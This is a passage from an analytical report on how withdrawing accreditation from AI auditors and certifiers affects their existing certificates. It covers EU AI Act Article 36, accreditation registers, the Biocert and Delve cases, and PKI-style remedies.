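The authority also has to assess what its decision means for the certificates, and report to the Commission and the other member states within three months. If it finds that some certificates were "unduly issued", it must order the assessor to suspend or withdraw them within a reasonable time. Article 36 does not define "unduly issued". A certificate for a system that never met the requirements would presumably count, but it is less clear whether one for a sound system that the assessor barely examined would. If not, most of a careless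 assessor's certificates could stay valid until someone found a fault in each system.

The order also goes to the assessor that has just lost its designation, and Article 36 has no provision for what happens if the assessor ignores it. However, the authority must pass the details to the provider's home country, which must take appropriate measures if the system may be dangerous.

Properly issued certificates can remain valid during a suspension if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and sets a timetable for fixing the problem. They can also remain valid without that finding if the authority confirms that the assessor will not issue or amend relevant certificates during the suspension, and states whether the assessor can still monitor the existing ones. If the assessor can't, each provider has three months to confirm that another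 notified body has temporarily taken over.

The rules for a full withdrawal are stricter. Certificates stay valid for nine months only if an authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk and if another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for them. That body must complete its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The provider's national authority can extend the nine months, three months at a time.

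A provider may have trouble finding a new assessor. Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), member states designate notified bodies for particular types of AI, with separate codes for emotion recognition and for systems that process audio, for example. The new assessor needs the right codes, and the failed one may have been among the few that had them.

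A notified body can also leave voluntarily, normally with a year's notice. Its certificates can last for nine months after it stops work if another body takes responsibility and finishes a full assessment in that time. Unlike the rule for forced withdrawal, this rule does not require an authority to confirm that the systems are safe. An assessor under investigation might therefore prefer to resign, although the authority would still have to review its certificates.

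### A worked example

Suppose a Dutch notified body certifies a Spanish company's emotion-recognition system, which an Irish call centre uses to detect angry callers. The certificate dates from 1 February 2028 and lasts four years, the maximum for this type of system according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. A month later, the Dutch authority withdraws the notified body's designation but finds nothing wrong with this certificate.

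| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The Dutch authority withdraws the designation and tells the Commission and the other member states |
| 11 March 2028 | Last day for the assessor to tell the Spanish company |
| 1 June 2028 | Last day for the Dutch authority to report on the certificates |
| 1 December 2028 | The nine months end, if the certificate met both conditions |
| 1 March 2029 | The successor's assessment is due; on a strict reading, no extension can go beyond this date |
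| 1 December 2029 | On a looser reading, the last possible extension ends |
| 1 February 2032 | The certificate would have expired if the assessor had kept its designation |

The two readings arise because the Act allows "additional periods of three months, which shall not exceed 12 months in total". If the limit applies only to the extensions, the certificate could last for 21 months after the withdrawal. If it includes the first nine months, only one extension is possible, and the certificate ends on the day the successor's assessment is due. The second reading aligns the deadlines, but the plural "periods" is hard to reconcile with it. The wording therefore seems to favour 21 months, though a court might disagree.

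The Spanish authority has to confirm that the system poses no risk, but Article 36 sets no deadline for this after a withdrawal. If the authority acts quickly, it will decide before it has seen the Dutch report. If it waits for the report, it is unclear whether the certificate is valid in the meantime.

The hospital group's diagnostic assistant could follow a different route, because the Act requires providers of AI medical devices to use the assessment procedure in medical device law.

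### Who has to be told

Article 36 does not require anyone to tell the call centre. The assessor informs the provider, and the authorities inform one another and the Commission. When a certificate stays valid after a withdrawal, the national authority or the successor must also inform the other notified bodies.

Other parts of the Act do little to fill this gap. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider must inform deployers if it has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act. But a system can still comply after its assessor has lost its designation, so the Spanish company could reasonably say nothing while the certificate stayed valid. *Article 45* requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they have suspended or withdrawn, but it does not mention deployers.

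The call centre could check the Dutch body's status itself, because *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and their activities. If it checked in April 2028, it should find the body missing from the list. It would still not know whether its own system's certificate was in doubt, and it would have needed a reason to check.

### An untested rule

Article 36 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the amendments of July 2026 left it unchanged. The amendments did postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometrics and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

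One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards by then. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendments, also attributes the delay to slow progress in setting up national arrangements for assessment. Assessors that already work under EU product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. It is unclear whether any member state has designated a notified body under the Act yet, let alone withdrawn a designation.

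The amendments also created a faster way to remove a notified body from some assessments. The Commission is now responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and must delegate this work to notified bodies. If a body does the work badly, the Commission can end the delegation "with immediate effect". The new provision contains no rule on what happens to assessments the body has already completed.

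### Certificates from accredited certifiers

According to UKAS, ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, requires them to have procedures for suspending, reducing and withdrawing accreditation. UKAS lets correctly issued certificates stand after it withdraws a certifier's accreditation, but the certifier presumably can't continue its follow-up visits to the companies it has certified. A company that wants to keep accredited certification therefore has to move to another certifier, which must decide how much of the old certifier's work to trust.

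If a foreign buyer relied only on UKAS's accreditation of a certifier and UKAS withdraws it, the buyer's own accreditation body has nothing left to recognise. If ANAB has accredited the same certifier itself, its promise under the international agreement to accept other bodies' accreditations does not oblige it to copy UKAS's withdrawal.

### What a buyer can learn from a register

A buyer can check a certifier in the accreditation bodies' public records. UKAS reports that between April and June 2026 it suspended the entire accreditation of 19 organisations and withdrew that of three. Thirteen of the suspended organisations were medical laboratories, and only two were certification bodies. The three withdrawals were from a testing laboratory, a calibration laboratory and a provider of physiological services. These figures leave out partial sanctions, so a certifier that lost only its accreditation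 for ISO/IEC 42001 would not appear in them.

UKAS's list of withdrawn organisations covers only the past 12 months. Someone who looked for a certifier 18 months after its withdrawal would not find it there, and would instead have to notice that it was missing from the list of accredited organisations.

The American register goes back further. ANAB lists 78 withdrawals since January 2020, with dates and a reason of at most a few words. It describes 72 of them as voluntary, often because another company had bought the certifier. Only the entry for the certifier Graybie mentions a failure to meet requirements. ANAB had suspended Graybie six months earlier, giving the reason as "Financial".

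These figures may understate how often American certifiers fail, because a certifier in trouble can resign before anyone expels it. This may have happened with India's Vedic Organic Certification Agency. IOAS, which accredits organic certifiers, suspended the agency in November 2020, and the agency withdrew voluntarily 11 weeks later, according to IOAS's *Sanctions & Withdrawals*. A register like ANAB's might show a buyer only the word "Voluntary" for such a withdrawal.

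A buyer also can't tell from ANAB's register which certificates a withdrawn certifier had issued, or whether any of them were wrong. The register is mainly useful for prompting the buyer to ask the supplier more questions.

The certificate itself is even less reliable as a sign of current accreditation. IAS, another American accreditation body, keeps a list called *False Claims of Accreditation*. It includes a Californian calibration company that lost its accreditation in October 2019 and, IAS reported in March 2026, was still using the accreditation mark on its website. A Malaysian certifier lost its accreditation in June 2022 and was still issuing certificates with the IAS mark in May 2023. Many of the other organisations on the list never had accreditation, so it doesn't measure how often certifiers ignore a withdrawal, but it does show why IAS tells people to check its directory.

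### The Biocert case

In organic food, authorities have already had to respond when an accreditation they relied on ended. IOAS had accredited Biocert International, a certifier in Indore, India. IOAS also recommended certifiers to the authorities in Canada and the EU, which decided for themselves whose organic certificates to accept.

IOAS suspended Biocert on 31 May 2022. *IOAS Withdraws Accreditation of India's Biocert International*, from the trade news site texfash, reported that Biocert could not take new applications during the suspension but had to keep monitoring its existing clients. IOAS asked anyone who relied on the accreditation to take note. Biocert did not resolve the problems, and IOAS decided on 23 September to withdraw its accreditation. IOAS announced the withdrawal on 10 October, after the time limit for appealing had passed, because it does not enforce or publish a sanction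 while an appeal is in progress.

The Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) suspended Biocert on 5 August, 66 days after IOAS had done so. It cancelled Biocert's accreditation on 21 October, 11 days after the announcement of the withdrawal. The European Commission removed Biocert from its list of recognised certifiers through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1202*, which it adopted on 21 June 2023, nearly nine months after IOAS's decision.

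The Commission had strong reasons to remove Biocert. Several shipments from India and Egypt that Biocert had certified as organic contained substances that organic rules prohibit, including ethylene oxide, which can cause cancer and was usually present above the EU's legal limits for food. Biocert had also failed to correct the problems or show that its controls worked. The Commission treated IOAS's withdrawal as a further reason for the removal.

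It is unclear why this took so long. The Commission may have needed time to gather evidence, or it may have waited until it had enough changes to update the whole list, since the same regulation records other certifiers' new addresses. The regulation gives no figure for how much food entered the EU with Biocert certificates in the meantime.

Canada's response times also varied. It suspended ACT, a Thai certifier, five days after IOAS did in 2022, and CU India six days after IOAS did in 2023. But in 2021 it took 72 days to follow IOAS in suspending Biotropico, a Colombian certifier. So even an authority that regularly follows an accreditation body's decisions may take more than two months to act.

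Another Indian certifier, Faircert, seems to have had two routes into the EU's organic market. IOAS withdrew its accreditation of Faircert and its recommendation to the EU in November 2021, but Faircert also had accreditation from India's own authority, which the EU recognised. India had suspended that accreditation too, according to the 2023 regulation, which gives no date for the suspension. This is the closest parallel here to a CA with a second path to a trusted root, but the two approvals may have covered different products, so it is not clear evidence that Faircert used one to get around losing the other.

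### The case for grace periods

The main argument for leaving old certificates valid is that a product may be sound even though its certifier failed. When Canada suspended Biotropico again in March 2026 for failing to meet certification requirements, CFIA (2026) said there was no food safety risk and no recalls were linked to the suspension. Cancelling every certificate at once would have punished farmers who had followed the rules.

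Companies also need time to find a new certifier. The United States stopped recognising India's organic accreditation authority in January 2021. According to its *International Trade Policies* (2025), the US Department of Agriculture gave the affected Indian businesses 18 months to obtain certification directly. That is twice the initial period in Article 36.

Whether a grace period does more good than harm depends partly on how many of the certificates are bad. Let *q* be the share of certified systems that are unsafe, *h* the monthly harm from leaving one of them in use, and *c* the monthly harm from losing a sound one. Keeping all the certificates is better than cancelling them all if:

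*q* × *h* < (1 − *q*) × *c*

If an unsafe system does 19 times as much harm as the loss of a sound one, cancelling every certificate breaks even when 5% of the systems are unsafe. An authority is unlikely to know the true share on the day it withdraws a designation. After three months of reviewing the certificates, it may have a much better idea, and could then cancel the bad ones and keep the rest.

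If a hospital had to switch off a sound diagnostic assistant overnight, doctors might miss illnesses that the system would have found. A grace period may also make authorities more willing to act against a large assessor, because they would not have to shut down hundreds of its clients' products at the same time.

But Biocert's certificates covered food that contained a carcinogen, so a certifier's failure is sometimes a warning about the products too. AI systems also change faster than most certified goods. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate finding may be misleading within weeks, and this concern is even stronger when the assessor has lost its designation and the certificate may run for another 21 months.

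The Act reduces this danger by requiring a successor to take immediate responsibility for the system. Article 36 sets only a deadline for completing the successor's own assessment, so the level of protection depends on when the successor starts it.

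## Whether AI audits fail in the same way

An AI assessor's certificates can stay in use after the assessor loses its standing, much as a distrusted CA's can, but the reasons only partly match. On the web, a certificate usually survives because the CA has another path to a trusted root or because software never checks for revocation. In AI auditing, the rules often let an old certificate stand even if the assessor has lost its only source of recognition and everyone knows it.

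### Conditions for the failure

Five conditions contributed to the failures on the web, though not every case had all of them:

1. The CA has a second recognition link, usually a cross-sign.
2. The withdrawal removes only one of the links.
3. Relying parties do not check for revocation.
4. Certificates stay valid for a long time.
5. Nobody has a full map of the links.

Either a surviving link or a failure to check whether trust has been withdrawn can defeat a withdrawal on its own. Long validity periods prolong the exposure, and without a map of the links, someone is more likely to overlook one.

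Fixing only one of these problems may therefore achieve little. Suppose that half of the deployers holding an assessor's certificates never check them again, and that there is a 60% chance that another body will keep recognising the assessor. On average, 80% of deployers would still rely on the certificates, made up of the half that never check and 60% of the half that do. That average would fall only to 60% if every deployer checked, or to 50% if the other body always followed the withdrawal.

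### The hospital group's case as a graph

In the hospital group's case, the assessor has two recognition links:

British body → assessor → software company → hospital group

American body → assessor → software company → hospital group

The table applies rules like those of UKAS, which let correctly issued certificates stand after an assessor loses its accreditation.

| Action | Who still recognises the assessor | Status of the software company's certificate |
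|---|---|---|
| None | Both bodies | Valid |
| The British body withdraws recognition | The American body | Valid |
| Both bodies withdraw recognition | Neither | Valid for a while, if the assessor issued it correctly |
| The assessor withdraws the certificate | Both bodies | Invalid |
| The software company dismisses the assessor | Both bodies | Valid until it expires or the assessor withdraws it |
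| The hospital group rejects the assessor | Both bodies | Valid, except to the hospital group |

The biggest difference from the web appears when both bodies withdraw, because the software company's certificate can outlast both recognition links.

How many of the five conditions apply depends on the type of assessor.

| Condition | Accredited certifiers | EU notified bodies | Evaluators that developers choose |
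|---|---|---|---|
| Second recognition link | Sometimes; BSI has three | Not under the AI Act, since one state designates each body | Often no formal recognition at all |
| Withdrawal removes one link | Yes | No, it takes effect throughout the EU | A developer can end only its own contract |
| Relying parties do not check | Probably common | Unknown, as the rules are so new | Deployers may not know who the evaluator was |
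| Long validity | Certificates can outlast the accreditation | Up to four years for some systems | Reports may have no expiry date |
| No full map | Accreditation bodies keep separate registers | The Commission publishes one list of bodies | Contracts are often confidential |

The situation of accredited certifiers is the closest to that on the web. When one accreditation body withdraws a certifier's accreditation, the others may eventually do the same, as Canada and the EU did with the organic certifier Biocert, but that can take months.

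The EU gives a notified body a single designation, so no second recognition link remains if that designation is withdrawn. The body's certificates can still remain valid through the AI Act's grace period of nine months or more. The comparison with X.509 fits evaluators least well, because an unaccredited evaluator has no recognition link that could survive a withdrawal.

### The Delve affair

The nearest real test concerns Delve, an American startup whose software helps companies pass security audits. Several of its customers were AI companies. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous account accused Delve of faking compliance for hundreds of clients.

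The disputed documents were SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In a SOC 2 report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on how a company protects data. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security. Neither involves testing what an AI model can do, so the affair is evidence about security attestations that AI companies used and only indirect evidence about model evaluations.

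Delve prepared documents and collected evidence, while separate audit firms were formally the assessors and signed the reports. A group of former customers writing as DeepDelver (2026) alleged in *Delve* that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the firms signed without checking them.

Their evidence came from a spreadsheet that Delve had accidentally left public, with links to clients' draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 ISO 27001 forms. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports, and another, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492.

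Other writers have since described the 493 reports as nearly identical. The count shows only that they shared particular sentences, which a common template could explain without any fraud. The auditors' findings are harder to explain by a template. Of the SOC 2 reports, 259 were Type II, in which the auditor tests whether security measures worked over a period of time. According to DeepDelver, all 259 stated that the auditor could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left.

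Even if each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping every customer during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its own business.

Delve denied the allegations. After an anonymous email warned clients about the spreadsheet in December 2025, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, assured them that their reports were valid. According to TechInformed, Delve said on 20 March 2026 that it did not conduct audits, that only independent, licensed auditors issued final reports, and that customers could bring their own auditor. Delve described the allegedly fake evidence as standard templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

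The leaked files were drafts, so the auditors could have replaced the template findings with real ones. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports of one company, Ziina, and found that the auditor had added only a digital signature. It said the same was true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, Delve's defence is weak, but the comparison comes from an anonymous group with a grievance. In May, Chio (2026) noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that the allegations remained unproven.

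In April, Delve's founders claimed that a "malicious actor" had bought their product under false pretences and taken company data. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* also reports a class action against Delve, filed in California on 21 April. WeMoral sells software for whistleblowers and treats the allegations as fact.

### What LiteLLM and Context AI did

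LiteLLM makes software that lets developers connect to more than 100 AI models through a single interface. According to Digital Today, it had obtained two security certifications through Delve. On 24 March, six days after DeepDelver's article, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM's software that stole passwords and access keys. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's website still displayed both certifications on 25 March.

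On 30 March, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification again. Vanta, a competitor of Delve, would help it prepare, and LiteLLM was looking for independent auditors. The announcement did not mention Delve or tell customers to stop relying on the old reports. A TechInformed article published after the announcement (it includes download figures for 31 March) describes a page where LiteLLM offered its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reports to business customers on request.

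LiteLLM later announced in an undated notice, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, that an independent auditor had validated its new report. The notice does not cover ISO 27001. A customer with the old SOC 2 report on file would still have needed to hear about the new one and ask for it.

The attack does not show that LiteLLM's original audit was bad. The attackers got in through a compromised security scanner, and LiteLLM acknowledged that its own handling of passwords and software updates had made the damage worse. A careful auditor might have noticed those weaknesses, but a company can pass an honest audit and still suffer a break-in. The attack also drew attention to the certifications, so it is hard to know whether LiteLLM would have replaced them as quickly without it.

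Context AI, another AI company, also left Delve. Hackers had broken into Vercel, a company that hosts websites, after a Vercel employee connected Context AI's app to a work account. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, then pointed out that Delve had handled Context AI's certification. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context AI confirmed this. Context AI had moved to Vanta after the March reports about Delve and was obtaining new certification.

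Both companies acted within weeks, but a buyer might easily have missed it. LiteLLM did not name Delve in its announcement, and Context AI's connection to Delve drew wide attention only after the break-in at Vercel. To find out which of its suppliers had a Delve report, a buyer would have had to ask each one or search the leaked spreadsheet.

### How the professional bodies responded

In the United States, state boards license the accounting firms that sign SOC 2 reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets professional standards and runs a peer review system in which accountants examine one another's work. The AICPA announced that it was looking into the allegations and promised to act against its members if the auditors had not followed professional standards, had not enrolled in peer review or lacked a licence.

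Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that in May the AICPA warned reviewers about firms that produce the same report, risk assessment and tests for different clients. Such work does not meet professional standards, but a reviewer who reads only one file may not notice. The AICPA suggests that reviewers who see signs of trouble compare several reports, often about five. From 1 June, its staff also planned to contact the people in charge of reviewing firms that do SOC 2 work.

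This guidance would probably help reviewers catch the pattern that DeepDelver described. It does much less for people who already rely on a bad report. A firm that fails its review may have to change its quality controls or let an outsider examine its completed work, but neither step automatically removes a report from a client's website.

People can also report an accounting firm to a state board, as a contributor recommends in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*. Probo's *An open letter to AICPA and ISO accreditation bodies* (2026) claims that firms that signed meaningless reports kept their licences despite being reported repeatedly. Probo competes with Delve and has a reason to make the existing system look bad. It is unclear whether any state board or accreditation body has acted against a firm involved in the affair.

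No withdrawal is known, so the Delve affair cannot show whether a second recognition link would have kept the reports in use. DeepDelver found a draft with one audit firm's name on the cover and another firm's licence number inside, which hints that the signers may have been interchangeable. If two firms were signing the same template, disciplining one would not have stopped the other. But this was a single draft, and the mismatch may have been a mistake.

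The affair is better evidence that buyers fail to check. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies never looked at its employer's report and just ticked a box. Even before the allegations became public, though, other buyers asked for documents such as the results of a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a company's systems. The employer had never had one, and it lost several deals because it got stuck in security reviews.

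The reports also stayed in use for a long time. Software buyers generally expect a SOC 2 audit from the past year, so a report could remain acceptable for months after the anonymous email of December 2025. IANS advised Delve's customers to find out where they had used the reports and to narrow or remove their security claims until someone had validated them. Some customers may have done this without announcing it.

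### Whether a report signed before the withdrawal still counts

Computer scientists have had to answer a similar question about digital signatures. If a CA loses its standing today, should people still accept a document signed last year with a certificate from that CA? *How to avoid the Breakdown of Public Key Infrastructures*, by Braun, Hülsing and colleagues, compares three sets of rules, called validity models. Let *Tₛ* be the time of signing and *Tᵥ* the time of checking the signature.

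| Model | When a signature counts |
|---|---|
| Shell | Every certificate in the path is valid at *Tᵥ* |
| Extended shell | Every certificate in the path was valid at *Tₛ* |
| Chain | The signer's certificate was valid at *Tₛ*, and each CA's certificate was valid when the CA issued the next one in the path |

In each case, "valid" means that the certificate has taken effect, has not expired and has not been revoked. Most software uses the shell model, which makes sense for a browser because the website signs and the browser checks at almost the same moment.

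Someone may check an audit report months after the assessor signs it. Suppose an international group recognises the British body, which accredits the assessor in January 2027. The assessor signs one report in March. In June the international group expels the British body, but nobody withdraws the assessor's own accreditation, and the assessor signs another report in September. The hospital group checks both reports in November.

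| Model | Report from March | Report from September |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Rejected | Rejected |
| Extended shell | Accepted | Rejected |
| Chain | Accepted | Accepted |

UKAS's rule for correctly issued certificates is closer to the chain model or the extended shell model than to the shell model that browsers use. So is the AI Act's rule, though it adds conditions and a time limit. If the hospital group applied the shell model, it would reject a certificate that both sets of rules might still treat as valid.

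All this assumes that the dates are accurate. A thief who steals a CA's key can backdate a signature, so Braun and colleagues propose that the CA use a new private key for each period and destroy the old one. Someone who steals the current key cannot forge signatures from earlier periods. If the theft happened in period *c*, software accepts a signature from period *i* only if *i* < *c*. The scheme does not help if the CA itself lies about dates, as WoSign did.

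For an auditor, the equivalent of *c* is the date its work became unreliable, which may be long before anyone withdraws its accreditation. Suppose an auditor dismisses its technical staff in February and loses its accreditation in September. The extended shell and chain models would both accept the reports it signed in May, because it was still fully accredited then, but a sensible buyer would still want someone to review them.

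The same problem would arise with Delve if the allegations are true. The audit firms may well have held valid licences when they signed. The validity models test a signer's standing, so a worthless report could pass if the firm that signed it was in good standing.

American financial regulation offers a compromise. On 3 May 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, permanently barred the audit firm BF Borgers. According to the SEC's *Staff Statement on Issuer Disclosure and Reporting Obligations* (2024), the commission found that the firm had deliberately and systematically failed to follow auditing standards. Ho's *SEC Issues Staff Statement to Assist Companies Affected by Permanent Bar* reports that the fraud affected more than 1,500 filings.

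Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud* explains that companies did not necessarily have to amend their old filings, although SEC staff advised them to consider whether they should. *BF Borgers* (2024) adds that new annual reports could not include any audit report from the firm, even for an earlier year. A properly registered auditor had to audit every year that the company presented.

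An old audit could therefore remain part of a past filing, but a company could not use it to support a new one. This kept the audits from reaching new readers, and clients did not all have to correct years of filings at once. But it may have left investors relying on old numbers that nobody had properly checked. The rule also depended on a regulator with authority over every company that filed with it, and most AI assessors have no such regulator.

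### Buyers are not browsers

A browser looks for any path that works, but a purchasing officer who learns that the British body has withdrawn its recognition probably won't look for another body that still recognises the assessor. The software company's sales staff might, though, because they want to keep the contract.

People can also stop relying on an assessor before anyone formally withdraws its standing. LiteLLM and Context AI both sought new certification because of public reports, whereas a browser keeps trusting a certificate authority until it is updated. This is one reason to expect AI audits to do better than web certificates in a widely publicized scandal. But if a small certifier's loss of accreditation appears only in a register, there may be no news story to prompt people to stop relying on it.

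### Assessors without keys

A browser maker can block a CA's public key, but an assessor has no such key. It has a company name, some staff and perhaps a licence number, and the staff can take their methods and clients to a new company.

Pearlman's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* describes how this could happen with SOC 2. A new accounting firm can enrol in peer review and start signing reports, but its first review is ordinarily due only after 18 months. A firm that signed 20 reports a month could finish 360 before then. The delay is reasonable because reviewers need completed work to examine. But Pearlman warns buyers that "enrolled does not mean reviewed", since they may take enrolment as a sign of quality.

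Because the reviews are tied to the firm, the people behind a discredited firm could start another and get a further 18 months. Pearlman infers this from the rules and does not name anyone who has done it. DeepDelver alleges something similar on the client's side, that Delve switched audit firms whenever customers complained too often about the current one.

StartCom needed a signature from Certinomis to return to the web, and others could find and block the resulting certificate. An AI auditor that started a new company might leave a trace only in a business register. Refusing to deal with anyone who had worked at the old firm would be unfair to junior staff who had no part in its failures, so a buyer would also need to know who had been responsible.

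### An attestation as evidence

A browser has to accept or reject a certificate, but a buyer can treat an attestation as evidence that has become weaker. Suppose that 70% of the AI systems in some market are sound. A careful assessor certifies 95% of the sound systems and 10% of the others. The chance that a certified system is sound is then:

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

If the assessor certified everything without looking, the buyer would learn nothing from its certificate, and the chance would go back to 70%. If the buyer thinks the assessor is equally likely to have been careful or to have certified everything, the chance is about 81%. Whether that is high enough depends on the product. A hospital group might accept it for software that drafts letters but not for a diagnostic assistant.

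The reason for the withdrawal also matters. An assessor that lost its accreditation because it ran out of money may have done excellent work until the end. Certificates from an assessor that invented test results are worth very little, even if many of the systems it certified are sound. UKAS does not publish its reasons for imposing a sanction, so buyers often cannot tell these cases apart.

Some attestations also contain more evidence than others. If an evaluator publishes its test questions and the model's answers, another expert can repeat the work, and the evaluator's reputation matters less. A certificate that lists only a company name, a standard and a date depends almost entirely on trust in the assessor. Detailed model evaluations are therefore less vulnerable than management certificates to a loss of that trust, provided that developers let evaluators publish the details and the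 model is still available.

### When a developer drops its auditor

A developer that dismisses an auditor is more like a website that changes to another CA than a browser maker that withdraws trust from one. The browser maker acts for the people who rely on certificates, while the developer is the subject of the audit and may want to get rid of an unwelcome finding.

Developers have a reason to prefer lenient auditors, so they may also keep one they should dismiss. LiteLLM eventually replaced its reports, but it still displayed the old certifications a week after the allegations became public.

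When a listed company in the United States dismisses its financial auditor, or the auditor resigns, the company must file a public notice called Form 8-K, as Ho explains. Investors can then ask why the auditor left. The rule covers the auditors of a company's accounts, so it would not require an AI developer to file a notice for ending an outside evaluation of its models.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice. The developer ends the contract and accuses the evaluator of incompetence. It also complains to the British accreditation body, which investigates poorly and withdraws its recognition of the evaluator. The American body reviews the same complaint and finds nothing wrong with the evaluator's work. Its continued recognition gives hospitals a reason to keep taking the report seriously. If one withdrawal had ended recognition everywhere, it would have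 helped the developer silence an honest critic.

Suppose that the two bodies each have a 10% chance of withdrawing recognition from a good assessor and a 20% chance of failing to withdraw it from a bad one, and that their mistakes are independent.

| What the buyer requires | Chance of rejecting a good assessor | Chance of accepting a bad assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition from at least one body | 1% | 36% |
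| Recognition from both bodies | 19% | 4% |

A buyer that accepts either body's recognition protects good assessors well, but is also much more likely to keep accepting bad ones. If both bodies rely on the same complaint or flawed investigation, their mistakes will not be independent, and the second opinion will add less. Neither protection exists for evaluators without accreditation, and a critic has to rely on its reputation and the evidence it can publish.

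But developers may have good reasons to drop an auditor. A developer can often see more of an evaluator's work than anyone else. Its records might show, for example, that an evaluator ran 50 tests and reported 1,000, or that someone on the evaluator's staff copied confidential files. If deployers treated every dismissal as retaliation, they would ignore the party most likely to discover such misconduct. In the Delve affair, LiteLLM announced that it would replace its certifications more than a month before the AICPA sent its warning to peer reviewers.

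The developer may also have changed its model, so that an accurate report on the old version has little to do with the product a hospital is buying. The developer can fairly point this out without criticising the evaluator, and the evaluator's accreditation does not affect whether the developer is right.

Deployers can look for signs of which explanation is true. A developer that has caught an evaluator inventing results should disown the evaluator's favourable reports as well as its critical ones. If it keeps quoting the favourable ones in its advertising, retaliation becomes a more likely explanation. This test is imperfect because a developer might give up old praise to get rid of one very damaging report. A developer that blames a change in its model can make its explanation more believable by letting the same evaluator test the new version.

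## How a withdrawal could reach everyone who relies on an attestation

To act on the British body's withdrawal, the hospital group must hear about it and know which of the assessor's certificates to doubt. It also needs a rule for when the American body still recognises the assessor. Engineers have built or proposed remedies for similar problems on the web, and most of them could be adapted for AI audits. They would probably take more work there, because people would have to make judgements that software can't.

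### One identifier for each assessor

Chrome can block a CA's public key wherever it appears. A permanent identifier could serve the same purpose for an assessor if every accreditation body and attestation used it. The hospital group could then find all the decisions about the assessor with one search, and block the assessor regardless of who else recognised it.

*OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for networks of organisations that need to trust one another online. Each member has a globally unique identifier and may belong to more than one network. But one organisation may register as several members. An assessor that did this could lose its standing under one identifier and continue under another, so a register of assessors would have to allow each company only one identifier.

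The assessor's staff could still start a new company. To make this visible, the register could record who owns each assessor and which lead auditor, but not which junior staff, worked on each attestation. Hiller and colleagues recommend something similar when a CA changes owners. Everyone who had cross-signed the CA would state publicly whether the cross-sign should remain valid, and the new owner would acknowledge the obligations that come with it.

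A block also needs a stated scope. After Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting the CA Entrust, someone asked in the discussion *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (2024) whether Gmail would still accept Entrust's certificates for company logos. Google replied that it was assessing the situation. Similarly, an assessor that fails at testing medical AI may still be competent to audit data security.

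### Short validity with renewal

Cross-signs typically last years, and sometimes decades. Hiller and colleagues recommend much shorter periods, ideally about four days, so that even software that never checks for revocation soon stops accepting a forgotten cross-sign. CAs would have to automate the renewal of cross-signs, as Let's Encrypt did for website certificates.

AI audits cost too much to repeat every four days. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a limited audit of a frontier system costs at least $300,000. But an accreditation body could renew its recognition of an assessor without repeating any audits, by signing a short statement each month. If it stopped signing, its recognition would lapse within a month, even for buyers it didn't know about. A certifier with three accreditations would need 36 of these statements a year. The main danger is that a clerical mistake could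 end an honest assessor's recognition, though renewing halfway through each month would leave two weeks to notice the mistake.

The joint product from the AICPA and AIUC already repeats its technical tests every quarter. If a failed or missed test ended the certificate, exposure would last no more than about three months. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. This approach suits AI better than a fixed expiry date, because a developer may change a model the day after a test. However, the developer usually knows about the change first and has a reason to call it minor, so the assessor should define in advance which changes count.

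### How fresh the evidence must be

A CA normally decides how often to publish its revocation list. In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), the cryptographer Rivest argued that the relying party runs the risk if a certificate turns out to be bad, so it should decide how recent the evidence must be. For example, an electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may need proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly list cannot provide.

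Rivest also wanted the person presenting a certificate to fetch the fresh evidence. In the AI case, the software company would have to bring the hospital group a recent statement of the assessor's standing. This gives the work to the party that wants the sale. If the company brought no such statement, the hospital group would refuse the certificate instead of assuming it was still good.

Rivest proposed certificates with three phases. The issuer guarantees the certificate until a first date and expects it to remain valid until a second, after which nobody should accept it. Between the two dates, a relying party with little at stake can accept the certificate, while a more careful party asks for a newer certificate.

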